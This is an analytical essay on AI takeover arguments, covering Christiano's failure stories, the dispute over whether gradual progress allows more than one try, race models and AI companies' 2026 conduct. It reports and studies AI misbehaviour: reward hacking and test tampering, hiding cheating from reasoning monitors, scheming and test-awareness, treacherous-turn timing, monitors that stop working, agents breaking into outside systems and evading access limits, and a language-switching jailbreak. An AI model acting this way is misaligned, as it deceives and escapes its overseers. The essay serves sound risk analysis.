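This is a treacherous turn set off by an emergency rather than by a rise in the systems' abilities. The same emergency can give many systems a reason to defect at once, and each defection lowers the risk for the next system that defects, so they don't need a secret agreement. But influence-seeking does have to be common. If only one bank supervisor in a hundred had the wrong aims, the other ninety-nine might contain it.

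Christiano expects both problems to be worse when progress is faster. With a fast enough takeoff, he would expect much the same failures to happen inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. But he says he is "scared even if we have several years".

### AIs together against humans

Unlike the classical argument, neither of Christiano's stories requires one AI to get ahead of the others. Ten companies might have equally capable systems that do nearly all the work of running banks, power grids, police forces and armies. No single system could defeat the other nine, so none would have a decisive strategic advantage. But if all ten stopped doing what people wanted, people would be in serious trouble, because they could not quickly do the work themselves and might not even understand how it was done.

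AI might dominate even if rivals have had years to catch up, because the rivals' own AI systems are part of the problem. A government worried about a competitor's AI will usually respond by using more AI itself, which makes humanity as a whole more dependent on AI.

But an argument about AI systems collectively depends on their failures coinciding. Humans have controlled many things stronger than themselves, often by setting one against another, and AI systems with different faults might expose one another. Their faults might well coincide if the companies used similar training methods or copied one another's models, or if all the systems were optimizing for similar measures. The classical argument doesn't need these assumptions because it involves a single agent.

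### Would people see the fault and fix it?

One objection is that gradual progress gives people time to learn. Adamczewski argued that AI would stay at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with it, see small accidents and correct the misalignment that caused them. He accepted that a moderate jump in capability might lead to accidents that killed thousands, but thought only a very large jump would produce a single moment at which AI caused an existential catastrophe.

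AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, develops the objection. Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, gave an extremely rough estimate of 90% that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no extra work from those worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would learn from those failures. He also thought developers would have a strong motive to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

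He also argued that an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people first, because they would switch it off if they could see that its plans threatened them. Like Adamczewski, he expected weaker systems to try deception earlier and be caught. He also expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would come to rely on concepts that humans use, such as agency and deception. Researchers might then be able to find the part of a system that represents deception and monitor it. He admitted that this was closer to an intuition than an argument.

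Shah traced his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers to how people would respond when an AI system fails. He expected people to find and remove the cause, while the others expected them to patch the symptom, release the system again and hope it works. As evidence, he cited the large amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair to some groups. Companies kept those systems in use in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

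His 90% covers only AI that works against people. In the same interview he says people could also gradually hand power to systems that do things better than they can, until the systems run the whole economy and humans have little say. He accepts that this could amount to an existential catastrophe without any deception. His argument about catching early liars is therefore much weaker against the story about measures than against the influence-seeking story.

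Shah also answered the objection in a comment on Adamczewski's piece. He wrote that people may see the misalignment early and still find it hard to fix, while the system remains useful because it is "aligned enough" at its current ability. For example, an AI bank supervisor that conceals a few bad loans but catches most frauds may be better than the human examiners it replaced. A sensible minister would keep it running while engineers looked for the fault. If they haven't found it when the next version arrives, the case for keeping the system will look even stronger, because the new version will be more useful. The fault grows more dangerous with each version, even though each decision to continue seems reasonable.

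This makes the fairness example less reassuring than Shah took it to be. Companies kept using a flawed system while researchers worked on the flaw, which was sensible only because the flaw could not get out of hand in the meantime. Researchers would have to fix a misaligned system before it became capable enough to resist the fix. Shah still expected people to manage this, but he said his optimism came mostly from a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems. He said nobody yet had a good account of why the failure would not happen or how people would fix it.

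Another commenter on Adamczewski's piece was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but was less sure about faster ones. The commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents in which nobody solves alignment. In this scenario, some countries ban the research, while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help. Competition gives countries and companies another reason to continue. People also dispute whether practice on weak systems prepares anyone for a critical try, a moment when AI could take control if it tried. Shah's reply doesn't depend on competition or on how that dispute is resolved, since even a careful developer with no rivals might keep using a faulty system that does more good than harm.

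### What training has produced so far

Christiano wrote before there was much evidence about how capable AI systems behave when trained to pursue a score. Researchers now have a good deal of it. Some systems engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way their developers didn't want. By 2025 this was a familiar problem in models that companies trained on programming tasks. Some models tampered with the tests used to check their work instead of solving the problem.

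In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported using a second model to read the reasoning that a model wrote down as it worked. This exposed much of the cheating, because the model often stated what it was about to do. The researchers then penalized the model for writing such thoughts. With enough of this training, it stopped mentioning its plans but went on cheating. Shah's opponents had feared this kind of fix, which hides a fault without correcting it.

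These results strongly support the first part of the story about measures, since they show that a capable system will exploit the gap between a score and its purpose. They don't show whether people would lose the ability to close such gaps, because in these cases the tasks were small enough to check and people found the cheating.

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments in which leading models sometimes hid information or secretly broke rules. Training the models against this made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which probably accounted for some of the improvement. This makes it harder to catch deception while systems are weak, because a model that behaves well only when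 it suspects a test would produce the same good results. But the researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, and lying in such situations is very different from pursuing influence for years.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found a possible link between the two kinds of failure. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in unrelated tests and sometimes sabotaged work, though nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training restored its good behaviour in conversation but not in tasks where it acted more independently. Christiano had written that there is no clean line between a system pursuing a measure that has broken down and a system that no longer pursues the measure at all. The experiment is some evidence that one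 can lead to the other, though the researchers had supplied the cheats. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated. If training usually produced influence-seeking, one might have expected to see more of it by now. The article also includes a warning that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models are not really superhuman. Good behaviour in current models is therefore only limited reassurance about later ones. Bad behaviour is limited evidence too, because developers who catch a model cheating may learn to remove the fault. Shah's optimism depends on their removing it in time.

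## Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance to succeed

People who fear an AI takeover think developers must remove faults before the first critical try, which is the first time somebody runs a system that could take control if it tried. If that system is misaligned and takes control, nobody can correct the mistake, so alignment has to work on that try.

People often conflate the claim that failure would be irreversible with the claim that nothing developers learn beforehand will prepare them well enough. The first doesn't need a discontinuity, because a takeover would be just as hard to undo after ten years of steady progress as after a sudden jump. The second depends much more on how AI progresses. After a jump, the first dangerous system would be unlike anything developers had studied. If progress were gradual, they would already have spent months with a system almost as capable.

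### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, everyone will die, whatever the builder's intentions. One of their main reasons is that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They compare the task to launching space probes and running nuclear reactors, where engineers must solve hard problems before they can test their solutions in real conditions.

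In *More Was Possible*, her review in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that this reasoning depends on fast takeoff, which the book covers in two sentences of its introduction. She argued that a single attempt is hopeless only if studying present systems can teach developers nothing about superintelligence. She thought that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier did not accept this. She found it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, doom was certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

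Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title uses the book's initials. He asked readers to imagine that people notice late that an asteroid is heading for Earth. They know a great deal about flying spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. Harms accepted that weaker AI systems would teach developers something, and wanted AI to advance slowly partly for that reason. But he argued that a weak AI's failed takeover attempt would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. In a remark that a reader quotes under Harms's essay, Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but disagreed that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing.

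Harms is right that developers can have a single attempt without a discontinuity. But his asteroid example also shows that having a single attempt doesn't by itself make failure certain, since the chance of a miss depends on how good the preparation was. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon and came home. Two months later Apollo 11 made the first crewed landing, which nobody could fully rehearse, and succeeded. Steven Adler's review of the book gives an example of a failure, the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its builders had not perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet.

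### What the book assumes about self-improvement

Harms also denied that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, and the book's online supplement mostly supports him. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They warn against taking comfort from smooth trends such as METR's time horizons, because a quantity can rise smoothly and still cross a threshold beyond which its effects change drastically, as when a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

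They expect a takeoff, but their argument that people get only one chance uses a different premise. In a passage that a reader copied into the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they say that people need to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them. In the supplement, they respond to the idea that the world could get through by trial and error, saying that early errors would leave no survivors. Neither statement mentions self-improvement, and both require only that some system be the first that could defeat humanity.

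The story in the middle of the book also has no intelligence explosion. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and gains control of the world. It considers making itself far more intelligent but decides to wait, because it has not worked out how to make a stronger version keep its aims. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument does not need an explosion.

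In the comments under his essay, Collier agreed that it was inaccurate to say, as she originally had, that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. But she maintained that the story needs a radical discontinuity between Sable and earlier systems. Sable's engineers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it plans its escape and starts thinking in a way that their monitoring tools can no longer interpret. Another commenter replied that the difference between Sable and earlier systems results from three plausible engineering advances and is about as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The commenter added that models in the story had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable was the first that could carry out such a plan.

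Collier asks why, in that case, lessons from controlling the earlier models would not help control Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the earlier safeguards were "clever tricks" that fail against a sufficiently deep intelligence. Collier calls this a parable rather than an argument, and she has the stronger case on this point. Some safeguards do fail against a smarter system, but calling them "clever tricks" doesn't show which ones will fail, or when.

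By the end the two sides were much closer. Collier said she would have agreed with a book arguing only that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. She thought the case was perhaps plausible without a discontinuity, but could not see how it was certain. Harms, who apparently wrote the reply, agreed that the book does not show that death is certain, and added that nobody can easily predict how good alignment research will be when superintelligence arrives. This leaves open whether a high chance, short of certainty, would justify the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

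### Ten slightly stronger systems

Suppose a company releases ten AI systems, one every six months, each a little more capable than the last. The defences against a takeover are just strong enough to stop System 7, so the first seven systems have almost no chance of taking control. System 8 is only a little more capable than System 7, but it would more likely than not take control if it tried. The question is how much the company's experience with the earlier systems helps when it builds System 8.

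Gradual progress helps a great deal with faults that appear whether or not a system is powerful. System 8 has had nearly the same training as System 7, so most of its faults will be familiar. If Systems 3 to 7 all cheated on programming tasks for a reason that engineers understood, and removing the cause worked each time, it will probably work again. The company has also learned how to run a system safely, which of its tests are misleading and how quickly it can withdraw a bad release.

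Experience with earlier systems helps far less with a fault that appears only when a system could succeed in taking control. Suppose that every system since System 4 has had the wrong aims, and has understood that developers would retrain it if it showed them. Each would try to take control if it thought it had at least an even chance. System 7 estimates its chance at 1% and behaves perfectly. System 8 is only slightly more capable, but it estimates 55% and tries to take control. Harms allows for this, saying that the first dangerous AI might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, since weaker systems would gain nothing from it, though he considers it a hard call.

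This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and the good behaviour of the first seven systems is no evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the supplement. They don't think alignment has to be perfect, but they say an AI might act well 95% of the time now for reasons that will no longer apply later.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls this division of the world into before and after "anti empirical", since no evidence gathered beforehand could change its proponents' minds. The complaint would be fair if good behaviour were the only evidence available, but developers have other ways to find out about hidden aims while a system is weak.

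One possibility is that a weak system tries to take control too early. A commenter under the same essay suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. Whether System 6 would do this depends on its successors. If it expects System 8 to take control and pursue the same aims, it does better to wait. If it thinks its own chance, however small, is better than the chance that some later system will both take control and share its aims, it does better to try now. Failed attempts that serve as warnings are therefore more likely if training produces different wrong aims each time than if it keeps producing the same ones. Nobody knows which to expect, but a company that reuses its methods has some reason to fear that the aims will stay the same.

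Developers can also give a system a false opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does. In the book's story, earlier versions of Sable fall into such traps. In the example, engineers might persuade System 6 that it could escape unnoticed. This would expose an aim that ordinary tests miss, as long as System 6 did not recognize the trap. But models have already shown some ability to tell when someone is testing them. In a debate with Yudkowsky's side that a commenter quotes under Harms's essay, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that, if progress is gradual, it matters whether people would have seen the strange behaviour in weaker models had they looked harder. If Systems 4 to 7 already have the wrong aims, the company has two years to look for them in systems that can't yet resist. This is the best reason to think that gradual progress helps even against a system that behaves well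 only while it is weak.

### When the monitoring stops working

An alarm may also stop recognizing dangerous thoughts if the system's way of thinking changes. In passages that commenters quote in the exchange with Collier, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm that responds to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might work in English and Spanish but fail once the speaker thinks in terms of electricity and air pressure. In a real example they give, AI companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get past the refusals. Another commenter imagines a humourless overseer that controls an earnest model until the model learns sarcasm.

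Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of breaking in this way at each step in the series. If it breaks between System 4 and System 5, the company loses an alarm but finds out and repairs it. Only a break between System 7 and System 8 leaves the company without a working alarm on a system that could take control, and the chance of that is 10%. If the company instead went straight from System 1 to something as capable as System 8, it would cover all seven steps at once, and the chance that monitoring broke at one or more of them would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

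In the example, a discontinuity makes this failure about five times as likely, but it can happen without one. The calculation assumes that the company notices each break and repairs it before the next release. If it doesn't, faults accumulate and the advantage of small steps shrinks. The calculation also covers only the chance that nobody is watching properly, and catastrophe would still require System 8 to have the wrong aims.

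System 8 would not be the last critical try either. Even if it is aligned, Systems 9 and 10 could still take control unless earlier systems help people stop them. If each of the three has an independent 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all three are aligned is only 73%. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, but it can also create more points where failure would be fatal.

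### Whether any system has to be the critical one

Some people doubt that there will be anything like System 8. In the discussion under Harms's essay, a commenter who appears to be Matthew Barnett compares AI with genetically engineered people. As the technology improved, such people would become healthier, stronger and cleverer than everyone else, and gradually hold more of the wealth and the important jobs, but there would never be a moment when somebody built "the superhuman". The commenter expects AI systems to gain control gradually too, so companies could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and fix the next version. He gives the example of Sydney, a persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted. According to Collier, Sydney flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Microsoft then corrected the chatbot.

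Barnett admits that the engineered people would at some point be able to take over by force if they acted together, though he thinks they would more likely gain power by ordinary means. If the same is true of AI, there is a critical moment, even if nobody can date it and no single system is responsible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an advantage that many AIs hold jointly as a kind of decisive advantage. Another commenter answered Barnett that the point of no return might come long before anyone noticed a takeover, because too much would already depend on AI for people to turn back. Barnett's argument makes a sudden coup by one system seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people could always undo their mistakes.

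Collier's own objection is that no particular level of intelligence lets a system take over the world, since the result also depends on the world around it. In many takeover stories the AI designs a pathogen, but the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do this without many slow laboratory experiments. She expected that a wide range of AI systems would exceed human experts and still be unable to take control alone.

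In the example, stronger defences might prevent System 8 from taking control, so that only System 10 could. People could also lower the threshold by letting System 6 run banks and armies. Developers therefore have some influence over when the first critical try comes, but they may use it badly without realizing it.

### Who would be working on the problem

Collier also credits Shlegeris with the point that the world will probably look very different by the time people build superintelligence, because AI will keep improving until then. One difference would be who works on alignment. If Systems 5 to 7 are valuable products with visible faults, many engineers will work on those faults for commercial reasons. With a sudden jump to superintelligence, most of the preparation would fall to the much smaller number of people who already worry about extinction.

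AI systems could also do some of the work. In a passage quoted under Harms's essay, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects to asking whether humans can align strong superintelligence. He asks whether humans can align or control a system slightly below human level, then whether humans and that system together can manage human-level AI, and so on upwards. Under this approach, people would never have to align a system far more intelligent than everything helping them.

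Both kinds of help can fail if a system behaves well only while it is weak. Commercial engineers fix what customers complain about, and customers would have no complaints about such a system. System 7 can help check System 8 only if System 7 is itself trustworthy. MacAskill's sequence of systems could still fail at the first dangerous one, but each trustworthy system makes the next easier to get right, an advantage a single leap would not offer.

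### Checkpoints on the way to superintelligence

A more popular version of the case for optimism holds that people will have many chances to stop before AI becomes dangerous. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it in three premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
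2. These include the choice to build it at all, to give up control of the resources it runs on, to automate the whole economy, to give it access to weapons of mass destruction and to leave it running once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

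Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the first comes after superintelligence has arrived, when it is too late. A superintelligence is far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money in financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. This is a strong reply to Schmidt, but it depends on superintelligence arriving before the later checkpoints. If progress is gradual, people will decide whether to let System 6 run factories or weapons while it is still too weak to resist them. The later checkpoints may therefore be much more useful in a slow takeoff than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

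They argue that the choice to build a superintelligence is a safeguard only if people recognize that they are about to build a dangerous system and cooperate to stop everyone from building it, and their doubts about this apply to other dangerous systems too. Developers have often found it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. Gradual progress also makes the danger harder to recognize, because System 8 will look much like System 7, which turned out to be harmless, and nobody can tell which step will produce a dangerous system.

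On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues cite the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading company paused. The letter came before any serious accident, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do after one, but it shows that an opportunity to stop does not ensure that companies will. Competition may keep them from acting even when they recognize the danger.

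### Gradual arrival and recoverable failure

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong 2026, first released in December 2025) examined where experts' reasoning about AI risk diverges. It used AI models to break statements by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, then compared pairs of opposing arguments. On existential risk, it compared arguments for 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Of the disagreements that didn't merely follow from others, about 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts and about 11% values.

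Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to contain harmful ones, as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail, and argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a computer break-in but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

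The study covers only podcast guests, and the AI models had to infer some premises that speakers never stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues traced four other disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy to their disagreement about gradual arrival, but counted whether failures are recoverable as a separate source of disagreement. LeCun could be right that superintelligence will arrive gradually but wrong that people could recover from a failure. The company in the example would be in that situation if System 8 had the wrong aims.

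## Competition as a reason why known faults go uncorrected

Gradual progress gives developers time to repair faults, but competition may keep them from using it. Suppose a company finds that its newest system sometimes evades monitoring, and that a proper repair would take eight months. Its closest rival is three months behind. If the company stops to make the repair, it will fall into second place, so it treats the symptom and continues development. Its engineers understand the fault and know how to remove it, and it may be years before any system could take control. The fault goes uncorrected because any company that stops to repair it loses ground to its rivals, not because nobody has time to react, as in the classical argument.

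For competition to replace fast takeoff in the argument for catastrophe, safety measures must slow a company down or make its systems perform worse, and rivals must gain when one company accepts that disadvantage. There must also be nobody with the power to make every company adopt the measures.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. The model has five quantities:

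- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and cutting corners decides the race.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

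Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 have both set their safety at 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by 0.01, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams have reason to cut. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

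The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team expects a value of 0.25, but would have expected 0.5 if both had taken every precaution. In general, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

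| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. When the importance of capability (μ) is 4 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are two.

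Surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.6.

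Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are and takes them anyway, so a known fault can go uncorrected even when people understand it and have time to fix it. But nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also treats the race as over once one team builds the first AI, because it assumes that this AI will be extremely powerful. That assumption comes from the classical argument, and gradual progress makes it doubtful.

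### Companies that outgrow their customers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a competition with no end point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and robotic manufacturing, until their network can operate without anyone outside it.

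The companies sell people many cheap goods, which makes it nearly impossible to show in court that they are harming consumers. They pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they would need for an audit. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

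Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure removes whichever company or country is slower. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's system would not be enough, whether takeoff is slow or fast.

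In the discussion under the essay, Paul Christiano agreed that better cooperation would help but argued that the story also needs a failure of alignment. He asked readers to imagine a fully automated company that trades in the same network and produces about as efficiently, but whose AI really does what its shareholders want. He could not see when that company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. In Critch's story the shareholders suffer with everyone else and in the end cannot collect their profits, so they must have accepted badly aligned systems because those were more capable.

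Critch largely agreed, and said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment. But he expected companies to use AI as soon as it was reliable enough to improve their own position, a much lower standard than being safe for an economy that people depend on to survive.

Competition can explain why people keep using a misaligned system, but not why the system is misaligned. The harm competition does depends on how much alignment raises costs or lowers productivity. If an aligned system were 1% more expensive to run, most companies could use it and survive. If it were half as productive, competitors would drive the companies using it out of business. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for very capable systems.

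### What can slow a race

Markets and courts punish unsafe products, so competition can also push companies towards safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. For example, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

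Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow every regulation. But he does not think liability or self-regulation is enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says the incentives "do not line up".

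A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so any damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to sue it. Customers can only punish faults they notice, and the companies in Critch's story please their customers almost until the end. Markets and courts should therefore work well against frequent, visible faults but poorly against a rare or hidden fault that could lead to a takeover.

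Rivals can also agree to slow down, but whether an agreement would last depends on what each side gains by breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this for the United States and China. In its example, the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If the US holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. The US therefore goes ahead. If it were confident that China would hold back too, it would prefer to hold back, since that would avoid the 10% risk without leaving the risk from China.

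Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their explanation implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table reverses these payoffs. With the payoffs in their explanation, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one half. If it were worth more than 10, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better to race whatever the other does, so trust would not help.

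The two-team example with *e* = 1 is more like a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the rival takes every precaution, a team gains by skipping a few of its own, so an agreement would need someone to enforce it. Which game better describes a real race depends largely on how much the winner would benefit from winning. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would face a serious risk of war, loss of control or a domestic coup.

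They are also optimistic about checking that states keep an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation would be right for a secret crash programme, but it is much less likely to hold if progress is gradual and each dangerous system is a slightly better version of a commercial product.

Gradual progress weakens one of the main motives for racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for a race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap. If military capability rises gradually, rivals can build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader is out of reach. This is a problem for arguments that rely on competition instead of fast takeoff, because the gradual progress they assume gives states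 less reason to race.

However, competitors' behavior depends on what they expect. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Donald Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI wins." Companies also have reason to hurry even without any hope of a decisive advantage, since having the best model for a few months brings in customers and revenue. In the race model, a rival's commercial success is bad but not disastrous, so *e* is well below 1 and companies can be more careful, but they have to run the race again with every new model.

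### How AI companies behaved in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies found serious faults in their own systems while competing closely with one another. Their behaviour is a rough test of whether competition keeps companies from correcting known faults, and the evidence is mixed.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition could therefore lead the company to continue development even when it knew its safeguards were inadequate.

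OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can slow down over known faults despite competition. In July, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in response and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

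These steps show that OpenAI was able to stop despite competition. But it took them after an attack that had already become public, and the next incident came only three weeks after it restarted its largest run.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and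 that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside the laboratory, where OpenAI's incidents began.

The finding that knowledge raises the risk concerns what teams know about capability, their own as well as their rivals', so evaluators of this kind need not make matters worse. An evaluator who reported only on precautions would give companies the evidence they need to trust an agreement without revealing who was ahead. This may be difficult in practice. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect.

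Governments were less willing to slow down. Trump rejected the idea, and Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it asks each company for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or single method of testing.

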